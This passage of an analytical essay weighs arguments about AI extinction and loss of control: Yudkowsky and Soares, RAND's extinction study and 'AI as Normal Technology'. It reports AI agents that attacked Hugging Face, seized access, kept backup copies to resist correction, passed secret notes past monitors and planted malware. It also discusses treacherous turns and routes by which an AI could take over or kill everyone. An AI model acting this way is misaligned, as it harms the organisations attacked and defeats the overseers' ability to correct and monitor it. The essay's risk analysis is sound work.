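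Thorstad then argues against this counting by applying it to a modified example. He replaces the "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states in which the agent does things like count sheep and which it can never leave. If Dreamland has 97 places to settle and there are still only three rooms, 97 percent of goals favour Dreamland. Either developers can make most agents harmless by offering them Dreamland, or a sensible agent would ignore the number of states in Dreamland because they are all much alike. In the second case, the number of states on each side was never a good guide to what an agent would do.

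Thorstad's last objection is to inferring an AI's actual goals from the range of possible ones. As an example, he says he would rather help an old lady across the street than rob, blackmail or murder her. Most possible rankings of these four options would make him a criminal, but that does not mean he narrowly escaped becoming one, because his upbringing did not give him a ranking at random.

These objections seem right about the theorem, but they weaken the book's argument less. Yudkowsky and Soares do not need most possible goals to be dangerous if they can show that the goals training produces are. Thorstad leaves the bank alone because he cares about other people, and Yudkowsky and Soares dispute, in their first premise, whether training can produce that sort of care. They also expect an AI to have many preferences. If it did not care about people, a single preference that more resources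 could always help to satisfy would be enough to put it in conflict with them.

Thorstad also argues, drawing on the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, that getting rid of people might reduce an AI's options, since it would have fewer others to interact with. This is true of an AI that values dealing with people, but much less so of one that could build any partner it wanted.

The 2026 incidents give the second premise some support on a small scale. OpenAI's agents sought better internet access before they had a definite use for it, and keeping backup copies on the German wiki was a mild form of resisting correction. However, no agent is known to have stopped OpenAI or the AI Security Institute from ending its run.

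### Whether people would lose

MIRI's main comparison for the third premise is chess, in which no person can now beat the best programs. It quotes Russell's view that the world is a larger board on which machines will eventually make the better moves. The period in which people and programs are evenly matched can be short. In Go, programs went within about a year from never having won a match against a professional to never losing one.

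But chess players start with equal forces and can see the whole board. A superintelligence would start with no army or factories, in a world it knew mostly from human records. It would need to learn many things that take time to find out however fast it thinks, such as how a new disease behaves in the body. MIRI accepts part of this, and notes that a car that goes 100 times faster does not make grocery shopping 100 times faster. MIRI thinks a very fast mind would rely on careful planning and simulation, as the designers of space probes do, and would prefer tiny machines or engineered microbes because experiments with them are quick.

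MIRI also argues that a superintelligence could prepare many different attempts at once, and only one would have to work. But each attempt would give people a chance to notice, and if they discovered the superintelligence early, it would have to confront them while it still depended on their electricity. It would therefore need to be good at secrecy as well as attack. Yudkowsky and Soares think it would be good at both, but they infer this from their definition of superintelligence, not from observation.

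Economists argue, more hopefully, that an AI might keep people around as trading partners. By Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, even someone who is better at everything can gain by trading with someone who is worse. MIRI answers that the law fails when one side gains more by taking over than by trading, much as people replaced horses once they had cars.

No present evidence can test this premise, because no superintelligence exists. The limited damage at Hugging Face provides almost no evidence of what a much more capable system could do. A Lawfare review from December 2025 lists three questions that the book does not settle: the outcome of such a conflict, how hard alignment is, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman AI. Some critics expect AI to spread through the economy slowly enough for people to build up defences.

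### The claim that there is only one try

Engineers usually make things safe by observing how they fail and fixing the problems. Yudkowsky and Soares compare superintelligence to a space probe, which nobody can repair after launch. Adler's review of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander, which apparently crashed in 1999 because its designers had not perfectly foreseen the conditions it would meet. The designers had excellent engineering and could test many of the parts beforehand, whereas AI developers, according to Yudkowsky and Soares, have nothing comparable.

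The claim is that developers can try to align weak AIs as often as they like, but get only one attempt with the first AI that could take over, and that good behaviour before then proves little. MIRI compares relying on such behaviour to judging how someone would use great power by giving them power in a board game while they know you are watching. This is Bostrom's treacherous turn, with more emphasis on the fact that testers can never offer the AI a real chance to take over.

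Many reviewers reject the idea of a single leap. If AI improves gradually, developers can release imperfect systems, see what goes wrong and fix it in the next version. They could also have years with AIs of roughly human ability, which could do much of the research on aligning their successors. The philosopher William MacAskill values this period so much that he leans slightly towards faster development now. In the comments on *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he argues that an earlier start would alert society sooner and would lengthen the later, most dangerous stage, because a shortage of computing power would slow progress then.

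In *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that their argument does not depend on how fast AI improves. Even if progress is slow, they argue, some system will be the first able to overpower people, and it will differ in important ways from all those that were weak enough to study safely. MIRI adds that aligning a superintelligence is too complex to entrust to unaligned AIs.

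Gradual progress narrows the gap between the last safe test and the first dangerous system but does not close it. How much that helps depends on how far the lessons from safe systems carry over to dangerous ones, yet the book claims near certainty that current methods will fail. Clara Collier, who reviewed the book for the magazine Asterisk in *More Was Possible*, makes this objection in a comment on *Contra Collier on IABIED*. She would accept that the chance of everyone dying is unacceptably high, but she thinks Yudkowsky and Soares's arguments show only that current methods might fail, not that they will.

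Yudkowsky and Soares's certainty is partly a matter of style. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* describes a dispute between MIRI and more cautious campaigners, in which each side sincerely believes its position and also thinks it is the better way to persuade the public. But the two positions lead to different policies. If current methods are certain to fail, no amount of safety work at AI companies can make up for building a superintelligence, so MIRI wants a worldwide ban. That same work could save a great many lives if the methods might succeed.

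The 2026 incidents gave developers several chances at the trial and error that the critics have in mind. OpenAI's agents attacked, the company stopped them, everyone survived, and the logs were available to study. But these systems had no chance of taking over, so such incidents can show how well a fix for one model holds for the next, but not whether it would hold for one that could take over. Newer models also recognise tests often enough to make even this limited evidence hard to interpret. Developers who improve their models gradually also may not know which release is the first that they could not stop, whereas a sudden leap in ability would at least be obvious.

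## RAND's study of whether an AI could kill everyone

Yudkowsky and Soares predict extinction without committing to how it would happen. In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Michael Vermeer and two colleagues at RAND instead examined whether an AI could physically kill everyone by any of three specific methods. They found no plausible way to do it with nuclear weapons, but could not rule out engineered disease. They thought deliberately heating the planet could kill everyone, but could not say what an AI would contribute.

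### The hypothesis

Vermeer, who worked with an engineer and a mathematician, explains the method in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They expected the hypothesis to hold because people are so adaptable, numerous and widely spread. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, and set aside whether it would try, the question Yudkowsky and Soares begin with. They also excluded any disaster that left survivors, even if society collapsed.

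One convincing scenario would refute the hypothesis, but if three people examined three threats and found none, that would not prove it, because there may be a scenario they did not think of.

### How mass death differs from extinction

About 8.2 billion people are alive, so even a tiny surviving fraction is a large number.

| Share of people killed | Survivors |
|---|---|
| 90% | 820 million |
| 99% | 82 million |
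| 99.99% | 820,000 |
| 99.9999% | 8,200 |

Vermeer thinks a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. A 2022 forecasting tournament defined extinction as a population below 5,000, which would require killing about 99.99994 percent of people. After a disaster that killed 99.99 percent, a second would have to kill more than 99 percent of the survivors, who would be scattered and wary.

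For extinction, a disaster's reach matters more than its deadliness. If a disease infects a share r of N people and kills a share f of those it infects, N(1 − rf) people survive. A disease that kills everyone it infects still leaves 8.2 million people alive if one person in a thousand never catches it.

Forecasters seem to agree that an engineered pandemic would almost always leave survivors. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) uses the tournament's results to estimate how likely such a pandemic, if it happened, would be to cause extinction. The probability is 0.2 percent based on the forecasts of superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, and about twenty times higher, 3.9 percent, based on those of experts in the subject.

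But the survivors would be worse off than they appear in the table. The 820,000 might live in thousands of small groups, without medicine or fuel and unable to find each other. Vermeer's team accepted that the risk of extinction could be high even with a viable population, because the next natural catastrophe would hit people much less able to withstand it.

### Nuclear war

An AI could cause a nuclear war in three ways, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), which quotes the study at length. A government could give AI a role in its nuclear decisions. An AI could deceive the people in charge with propaganda about an enemy or false technical data. It could also gain control of nuclear systems without permission. Automated systems on two sides might start a war by reacting to each other, even if no AI was trying to start one.

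Vermeer's team thought that even the worst nuclear war would leave survivors. The nine nuclear-armed states have a little over 12,000 warheads. If an AI launched all of them, the explosions could not hit everyone, and the fallout could not cover all the world's usable farmland. The fires would also produce less ash than the asteroid that wiped out the dinosaurs, though much less ash than that could still ruin harvests for years.

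A commission of 35 experts set up by the medical journal *The Lancet* took a darker view than RAND in October 2026 because of famine. Of the 17 threats to health it studied, it named only two that could cause human extinction by 2100: famine after a nuclear war and malicious use of AI. 凤凰网 reports that the commission thought both unlikely, which the headline of Euronews' *Malicious use of AI may end humanity by 2100, study says* (2026) leaves out. The commission's estimate for nuclear conflict was about 133 million deaths, or 1.6 percent of the world's population. So it agrees with RAND that a nuclear war would most likely leave the great majority of people alive, but disagrees about the most extreme cases.

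### Engineered disease

To kill everyone with a disease, an AI would have to obtain or design a pathogen, produce it and release it across the world. Vermeer's team judged that someone could probably engineer a threat that killed nearly everyone it infected, and that AI could help to spread it quickly. Infecting everyone would be harder, because communities that heard about a species-ending pandemic would cut themselves off and the AI would have to reach each of them. The team could not determine whether a pandemic of this kind was likely to cause extinction.

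Suppose that 1,000 communities isolate themselves and that the AI has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance that it destroys them all is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 23,000, and on average ten survive. If it can then try again with the same chance of success against each surviving community, the chance that it destroys them all rises to about 90 percent. These figures are invented, but a second attempt makes such a large difference that the risk of extinction depends heavily on whether the AI could keep working after society had collapsed.

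Most recent evidence on AI and biology is about whether AI helps people do laboratory work, which is a much earlier stage. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. Both groups could use the internet, and one could also use leading AI models without some of their usual safety filters. The volunteers had 39 four-hour sessions to complete a series of tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) finished the three central tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent).

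The models gave some help. The group with AI was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Combining all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62. Only nine people finished the central tasks, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit there. In one task the models often recommended the wrong materials, and both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single model.

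The trial took place in the summer of 2025, and developers have since become more cautious about their models. In September 2026, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower of its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which covers known kinds of weapons. In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher threshold, which covers new kinds. 凤凰网 also reports that Anthropic found five cases between December 2025 and August 2026 of people using Claude in ways that might support the development of biological weapons.

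This evidence concerns people who use AI as an assistant, so it is weak evidence about an AI acting by itself. The volunteers had to know what to ask, judge the answers and carry them out with little practical experience. An autonomous system would not depend on a beginner's questions, and it might hire or deceive people who already had the skills. But it would have no body, so if most of the volunteers failed because they lacked practical skill, the AI would face the same obstacle until it found skilled people or very good robots.

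The *Lancet* commission also focused on human attackers. Its only route from AI to extinction is people using AI to make biological weapons, so its ranking leaves out accidents. It estimated that malicious use of AI could cause the loss of about 10.4 billion years of healthy life by 2100, compared with 9.35 billion for nuclear conflict. The headline in 凤凰网, that AI is more likely than nuclear weapons to wipe out humanity, seems to be based on this comparison, but both losses are far smaller than extinction would cause. If 8.2 billion people died with an average of 40 years left to live, the loss would be 328 billion years, more than 30 times as much.

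### Heating the planet

Vermeer's team did not think that an AI could cause extinction by speeding up ordinary climate change, because some people could survive by moving, even to the poles. *Human extinction ‘now possible’ doctors warn* (Cribb, 2026) reports that the *Lancet* commission likewise treats climate breakdown as an extinction risk only in later centuries. But industry can make gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. The team calculated that a few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the mass of plastic the world produces in a year, would make the whole Earth uninhabitable for people.

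This route came closest to refuting the hypothesis. The team called it "a true extinction threat" but found it unclear what AI would add, since the danger comes from the gases, which people could also make.

Anyone who tried this would have to run an enormous chemical industry and hide its purpose from workers, suppliers and inspectors, which would be difficult. The release might also be detected in the air. In 2018, scientists reported from air measurements that emissions of one banned industrial gas had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. A release of 300 million tonnes would be more than 20,000 times as large. However, scientists took several years to notice the smaller increase, and detecting a release would help only if someone acted on the warning.

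### What an AI would need

Vermeer and colleagues concluded that an AI's attempt at extinction would fail unless it had all of these:

1. the objective of causing human extinction
2. control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or chemical plants
3. the ability to persuade or deceive people, so that they help it and do not discover what it is doing
4. the ability to survive and keep operating without people to maintain it

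Vermeer writes that none of the scenarios "could happen by accident", meaning that nothing would get through so many difficult steps without aiming at extinction. But an AI might acquire that aim by accident, and Vermeer accepts that someone could unintentionally build a system with all four capabilities. The AI would then be killing deliberately, even though its developers had intended no harm.

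The list also works as a set of warning signs, because an AI that gained any of the four would be closer to being able to succeed. Some are easier to watch for than others. People can check which power stations and chemical plants they have connected to AI, but they have no reliable way to tell what a system's objective is.

The third capability has attracted the most attention. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes seven indicators of its own, including scheming, manipulation and deception. Claude Mythos 5 showed some skill at the last two in the British government's cyber test. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report's finding that current systems cannot cause humanity to lose control. They would first have to become much better at planning over long periods, hiding their actions and resisting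 shutdown.

Other studies have looked for signs that do not depend on catching an AI in a lie. *The Ecology of AI Risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) derives three indicators from mathematical models of populations and ecosystems. Alvin Moon co-wrote both this paper and the extinction study. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), a report on exercises about AI-assisted biological threats, proposes better disease surveillance and early-warning systems. These measures would help whether a person or an AI caused an outbreak, because laboratories would detect it in the same way.

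Vermeer recommends reducing the number of nuclear weapons, restricting the most powerful greenhouse gases and improving pandemic surveillance, which would lower the risk from people as well as from AI. He also supports AI safety research, but opposes shutting down AI development because people value its benefits highly and the catastrophe is so uncertain.

### An AI that outlives its operators

AI models run on chips in data centres, which need electricity, cooling and repairs. People operate the power grid, deliver fuel and replace parts. Vermeer's team expected that if a pandemic killed enough of these people, this infrastructure would almost certainly shut down, and the AI would stop running before it could reach the isolated communities.

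An AI could prepare by storing spare parts and building its own power supply, but that would only keep it running for a while. If one chip in ten failed each year and nobody made new ones, half would be gone in less than seven years, and only about an eighth would still work after 20 years. To replace them, the AI would need the whole industry that makes them. Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips. They depend on machines from a single Dutch company, ASML, which buys parts from thousands of suppliers.

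Robots would have to take over all of that work, along with the mining and transport that support it. If robots could do 99 percent of the jobs but only people could make one essential kind of valve, production would stop when the last valves wore out.

Robots that already exist could help an AI long before then. RAND has warned in a separate paper that millions of robots might one day be "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI, though it expects the benefits of robots to outweigh the risks in most settings. In another RAND scenario, an AI controls water and power supplies as well as robots and drones. It could do great damage and perhaps hold people to ransom, but it would still depend on factories it could not run alone.

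As long as that dependence lasts, an AI that planned carefully and wanted to keep operating would have a reason to keep people alive. This is only partial protection. A system that misjudged what it needed might kill billions of people and then lose power, and one that planned well might help automate the economy and wait until it no longer needed people.

### Extinction that nobody intends

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a future in which the first of the four capabilities is unnecessary. Robots become common, then gain legal rights, and some countries let AI systems hold office. From 2030, robots take over nearly all valuable work and become the economy's main customers. Machines don't need food, so in one region after another it becomes more profitable to cover farmland with solar panels than to grow crops. People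 protest, but they have little money or political power left. Most people starve within a few years after farming ends.

The story's dates are very early, and it depends on governments everywhere allowing every step. Some of the killing is deliberate, since machines kill people who protest violently, but nobody sets out to exterminate humanity. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise expect that an AI pursuing other goals could kill people as a side effect of its industry.

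RAND concluded that extinction would not be plausible "unless an actor was intentionally seeking that outcome". This conclusion covered the three routes RAND had examined, in a world where people still grow the food and run the power stations. In Critch and Tsimerman's story, people have already lost those roles before they start dying, so RAND and Critch and Tsimerman could both be right. Robotics would remove the strongest practical obstacle to deliberate extinction and also make unintended extinction possible.

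### The dispute over known methods and loss of control

A month after the study appeared, the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit, published a reply called *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025). It objected that the study gave no reason why a future AI would limit itself to nuclear weapons, disease and climate, and that RAND's researchers had in effect tried to predict what something far cleverer than themselves would think of.

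One commenter answered that even a rogue AI would have a limited set of tools, and that the critics should begin by describing a method that RAND had missed. The Observatory did not offer one. The request is fair, although people can't describe a method they can't foresee, just as nobody in 1900 could have described a nuclear weapon. Still, any new method, like the old ones, would have to reach people everywhere, including those hiding from it, and the AI would have to keep going until it had.

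An AI could also combine methods or use them in sequence. RAND's researchers conceded that a capable adversary might do this, and that each method might then not need to be as effective by itself. They had judged each method by whether it could kill everyone alone, which is a higher standard than an attacker would have to meet. If one disaster left 820,000 survivors, the next would only have to kill that many people instead of 8.2 billion.

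The Observatory's main objection was that an AI would not need to kill nearly everyone to take control. After German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam in 1940, the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered. The dead made up about 0.013 percent of the population, and the same share of today's world population would be roughly a million people. Once an AI was in charge, the Observatory argued, it could cause extinction by any means and over any length of time.

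The same commenter replied that this changed the question, since RAND had deliberately studied only ways of killing everyone. The Rotterdam figure also makes conquest look easier than it was. The Dutch surrendered to an army that had already fought its way into the country and was threatening to bomb other cities, and Germany then needed soldiers and officials to occupy the country. An AI would similarly need robots or people willing to work for it.

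An AI that permanently took control would not have to kill anyone else to cause an existential catastrophe, so RAND's calculations about survivors do not rule one out. The Dutch regained their country after five years of German occupation, largely because there were armies elsewhere that Germany had not defeated. If an AI took control everywhere, no outside army would remain to free people.

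## "AI as Normal Technology" and the argument that accidents will stay limited

An AI that tried to take control would need money, machines and access to the systems people depend on. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Princeton University computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people can deny it these by fairly ordinary means. By "normal" they mean that AI will change society over decades, and that people can stay in control of it without drastic policies or a technical breakthrough. They do not mean that AI is unimportant, since they count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too. They present this forecast as the median outcome, not a certainty, and do not try to predict beyond it.

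### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish an AI's capability from its power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. People who fear superintelligence usually reason that AI will gain power as it becomes more capable, and that people will then lose control. But modern people have much the same brains as their prehistoric ancestors and can alter the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and tools. Similarly, an AI that knows how to run a chemical plant has no power over one until somebody connects the AI to the controls or it breaks in.

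Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably keep growing. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that a capable enough system will gain power, so the outcome depends entirely on its goals. Narayanan and Kapoor have little confidence that developers can get those goals right and would rather stop capable systems from gaining dangerous amounts of power.

That plan would fail if an AI could outwit any group of people, even people who used AI themselves. Chess programs are already that good, and a human partner can hardly improve on their moves. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute this to speed, which they think matters in few real tasks. Where it does matter, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build a narrow automatic tool for the fast part and people supervise the whole system. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained teams of people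 at forecasting events such as elections, where chance limits how accurate anyone can be, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think existing tests of persuasion don't settle the matter because the people tested have too little at stake. In one, a model tried to get people to give a £20 bonus to charity, which many people might do anyway.

But an AI might not have to persuade anyone to act against their own interests. The Claude Mythos 5 agent that tried to plant malware in an open-source project offered the maintainers what looked like a useful bug fix. An AI with money could also pay people.

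### Slow adoption as a safety filter

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products with them, and getting people to use those products. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, until their owners redesigned the buildings around production lines. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, taught itself chess in hours, but self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers could not let them learn through repeated crashes. Forty percent of American adults adopted generative AI within two years, faster than people adopted personal computers, but Narayanan and Kapoor point out that this figure does not measure how much they used it.

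Slow adoption would limit accidents because a system has to work well in small jobs before anyone gives it large ones. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would switch it off and redesign it. They therefore doubt the well-known story of an AI that turns all the world's resources into paperclips, since a system that followed instructions so literally would have failed many times before it controlled anything important.

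A deceptive system could pass the small tests to reach the large ones, as in Bostrom's treacherous turn. Narayanan and Kapoor call deception "a mere engineering problem", though an important one. Developers can examine a model's internals, use other AI systems to look for deception, and put further safeguards outside the model. But models have since become better at recognising tests, so a good record in small jobs is less reassuring.

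*GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, in the newsletter How to Think About Technology (2026), also found that people were taking up generative AI "in the most normal way imaginable". In *A few notes on the state of AI right now*, Karpf (2026) grants that AI is real but calls its promised future vaporware. Both observations are about how AI spreads through society, so they are only indirectly relevant to accidents.

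### Ordinary kinds of control

Public discussion tends to dwell on two ways of controlling AI, which are to give it good values or to have a person approve everything it does. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the second to turn into rubber-stamping, or to lose out to cheaper and less safe systems. They prefer methods that engineers already use elsewhere:

- audits before and during use
- monitoring that calls in a person when something unusual happens
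- circuit breakers, like the one that paused the E-mini market in 2010
- "least privilege", which means giving a system only the access its task needs
- actions that people can reverse

"AI as Normal Technology" also suggests having simpler, more reliable AI systems oversee more capable ones. It predicts that a growing share of human work will consist of controlling AI, much as factory workers went from making things by hand to supervising machines.

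### Accidents, arms races and misaligned superintelligence

Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies' incentives to limit accidents in general, with regulation filling the gaps. Self-driving cars are their main example. Uber, whose engineers had switched off the emergency brake before the fatal crash of 2018, later had to sell its self-driving unit. Cruise expanded aggressively, lost its licence and fell behind, while the more cautious Waymo took the lead. This pattern is encouraging, but it comes from four companies, and the fourth, Tesla, has also been aggressive and is still in business. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that a company could be so large that it might cause civilisation to collapse before the market punished it. They propose preventing that much concentration.

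"AI as Normal Technology" treats arms races as an old problem. Mine owners, meatpackers and steamboat companies all neglected safety while other people suffered the consequences, and the races ended when regulation made the companies bear them. The paper argues that countries probably won't race to use AI unsafely, because accidents mostly harm the country where they happen. It notes that countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not to run nuclear power stations carelessly.

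This comparison fits agents on the internet poorly. OpenAI's test agents did much of their damage to other organisations, and even a nuclear accident can cross borders, as Chernobyl's fallout did in 1986. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave military AI out of their analysis, so their argument doesn't address the risk of two armies' automated systems driving each other towards war.

"AI as Normal Technology" calls catastrophic misalignment a "speculative risk", meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could establish whether it is. In early 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course to hit or it was not, and better measurements settled the question. A 10 percent risk of nuclear war, by contrast, mostly reflects uncertainty about how events will turn out, which no measurement can settle in advance.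 A speculative risk in this sense need not be small. Astronomers could measure the asteroid from a safe distance, but according to Yudkowsky and Soares, the only conclusive test of a superintelligence is to build one.

Narayanan and Kapoor treat misalignment and accidents as separate risks, though a catastrophe from misalignment would still be an accident in the sense used here.

### Resilience or nonproliferation

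Governments could try to keep powerful AI in a few hands through licences, export controls and bans on open-weight models. Narayanan and Kapoor call this nonproliferation and think it is brittle, because a leak of weights or a cheaper way to train models could suddenly defeat it. Nonproliferation would also leave many services relying on the same few models, so a single flaw could affect all of them. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather see investment in resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it.

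The two approaches can conflict. Open models help defenders and limit the power of big companies, but they would make a superintelligence harder to contain. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge this, and therefore prioritize measures that would help in either case, such as early-warning systems, incident reporting and whistleblower protection.

The journalist Derek Thompson accepted the economic argument of "AI as Normal Technology" but not its view of the dangers. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, argued that AI's abilities can surprise even its developers, which could justify extraordinary restrictions on what companies release. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* replies that nuclear nonproliferation could work by controlling enriched uranium, while AI has no such bottleneck and open models trail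 the best closed ones by only months. It also notes that teenagers could once bring down major shopping websites, and that people dealt with this through better software, faster repairs and rewards for reporting flaws, without restricting access to computers.

In the same reply, Kapoor and Narayanan concede that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". They were writing about human attackers, but the point applies equally to an agent that attacks without being told to. The adoption process that keeps unproven AI out of hospitals does not stop an agent from breaking into a hospital's network.

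RAND gives some independent support to the case for resilience by treating the ability to manage large-scale AI risk as one of five races between nations, alongside the race to develop AGI. Recovery from extinction is impossible, but some of the measures that build resilience would also make extinction less likely. Good disease surveillance, for example, would give isolated communities more time to cut off outside contact.

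### The safety record of other technologies

Steamboat boiler explosions killed so many Americans that Congress passed a safety law in 1838. It did little, and in 1852 Congress passed a stronger law that required boiler inspections and licensed engineers. Explosions became less common, although the worst disaster, on the *Sultana* in 1865, killed more than 1,000 people. The safety of commercial flying improved much more. Arnold Barnett of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology estimates that a passenger's risk of death fell about 39-fold, from one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–77 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–22.

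These records show that people can make dangerous machines very safe, but doing so took many decades of investigating accidents, often fatal ones. That method suits AI accidents that leave most people alive and the evidence intact.

Ordinary defences also worked well in several of the 2026 incidents. A police system flagged Claude's false murder tip as spam, a maintainer refused the malware on GitHub, and a volunteer cleaned up the German wiki. Hugging Face itself detected the break-in to its systems and credited its own AI with much of the work, according to Scientific American.

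Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* points out that the open model GLM, which some people even celebrated for defending Hugging Face, only helped to analyse the attack afterwards. But Scott Alexander, who writes the newsletter, exaggerated the agents' success when he wrote that they got everything they wanted. METR later found that the agents never discovered a general way past the scoring system. Still, Hugging Face's defences revealed the attack but did not prevent it, and two of the organisations that Claude broke into noticed nothing.

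### How sceptics responded to the incidents

Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* describes social media users who dismissed the Hugging Face attack outright. They called it a marketing stunt, said that software has no intentions, or attributed it to hacking stories in the training data. Platformer replied that a company will hardly care whether the AI stealing its data is sentient. It is also unclear why OpenAI, if this was a stunt, would advertise that its own agents had attacked a partner for days without it noticing.

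More careful sceptics accept the danger but rank it below others. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, worries more about people using AI to oppress and kill other people. Archer (2026), in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, rejects the word "rogue" but still sees risks. Lee (2026), in *Secure What Is Already Here*, wants attention to return to everyday security work and asks whether people who believe the warnings are cashing out their retirement savings. That test is weak, because someone who saw a 10 percent chance of extinction would still need those savings in the other 90 percent of cases.

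Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) changed their position in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*. They now think they paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, and were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also think they underplayed how uneven AI's abilities are, and so underestimated how quickly it could improve at hacking.

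They kept the rest of their view. They think control methods that already existed would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, and that further spending on control will achieve more than further spending on alignment. But they reject the idea that 30-year-old security practice is enough. They want new research and better tools, and they want companies to be legally liable for what their agents do. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, its plan also went beyond alignment to include containment, monitoring and incident response.

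Kapoor and Narayanan also think the incidents support their "continuity hypothesis", because the agents' misbehaviour became widely known while they were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding what they did. This is a reasonable reading of the known cases. But those cases would not include agents that hid their misbehaviour well, and much of the activity from May and June became public only in September.

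According to Alexander, the economist Tyler Cowen took some comfort from the mildness of the attack. Alexander compares this to concluding from a slight cough that a cancer is not serious. A simple calculation supports some of his caution. If each incident had a 1 in 15 chance of being a disaster, there would still be about a 5 percent chance of seeing none in 44 incidents, the number on METR's list. Even a much longer run without a disaster would be weak evidence about more capable agents. In *'Warning shots' for AI*, 80,000 Hours also accepts that the incidents did no significant damage, but thinks loss of control could cause a global catastrophe within one to ten years.

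### Models that nobody has adopted yet

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) wrote in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that AI's risks arise when people deploy it, not when they develop it. The Hugging Face attack is a counterexample. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, so no customer had chosen to trust it. A developer can give a new model computing power, tools and other agents to work with as soon as it exists, even if adoption elsewhere is slow.

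Kapoor and Narayanan reply that controls should extend into the laboratory, through standards for how AI companies run themselves. This would help, and it fits their account of arms races, since OpenAI's lax testing harmed Hugging Face. But it makes the argument less reassuring. The original version relied on thousands of cautious hospitals, banks and regulators, each of which could refuse an unreliable system. The revised version also depends on a handful of competing companies taking precautions that some of them had recently skipped.

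"AI as Normal Technology" argues that markets and regulators made cars safer partly because people can usually tell which company's car crashed, whereas the harm from social media is hard to trace. Harm from AI agents can also be hard to trace, which is a further difficulty for the argument that accidents will stay limited. Hugging Face learned whose agents had attacked it only because OpenAI told it. A company has less to fear from customers or courts if the damage its agents do can't be traced to it.

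### Agents that act faster than people can review

The agents took 17,600 actions against Hugging Face. A reviewer who spent 30 seconds on each would need about 18 eight-hour days, but the agents gained administrator-level access in under 13 hours. This is consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's view, since they never expected people to approve every step. They would use automatic safeguards for actions that happen too fast for people to review. Anthropic's newer monitors, which block actions as they happen, are a working example.

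Such a safeguard has to detect what it should stop. Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026) reports that OpenAI's first attempt to stop the agents' messages failed within days. In *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, Verma (2026) argues that people's ability to detect a loss of control has not kept up with AI's capabilities.

EleutherAI's *Dynamical models of AI governability* describes a race between AI's ability to evade monitors and developers' ability to improve them. More capable AI is better at evading monitors but can also help build them. If monitoring stays ahead, developers can catch uncooperative behaviour and keep using AI to improve their monitors, but if it falls behind, they can no longer trust the AI help they need to catch up. On this account, a small lead for either side could grow, so steady progress in control so far would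 not guarantee further progress.

### The pace of progress

Narayanan and Kapoor expected inventions to arrive faster than people put them to use, so rapid progress alone does not refute their argument. Progress matters most where an AI can use a new ability without waiting for anyone to adopt it. Hacking is one such area, and Claude's results in Palisade's self-copying tests improved greatly within months. Speed and numbers also seem to help more in hacking than Narayanan and Kapoor's account of human abilities allowed for.

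theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, thinks the whole dispute comes down to whether AI will eventually do everything people can do, including managing other AIs. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that people can still limit what such a system has access to. That answer is strongest while people do the supervising themselves, and it weakens if competition leads them to hand the supervision over to AI.

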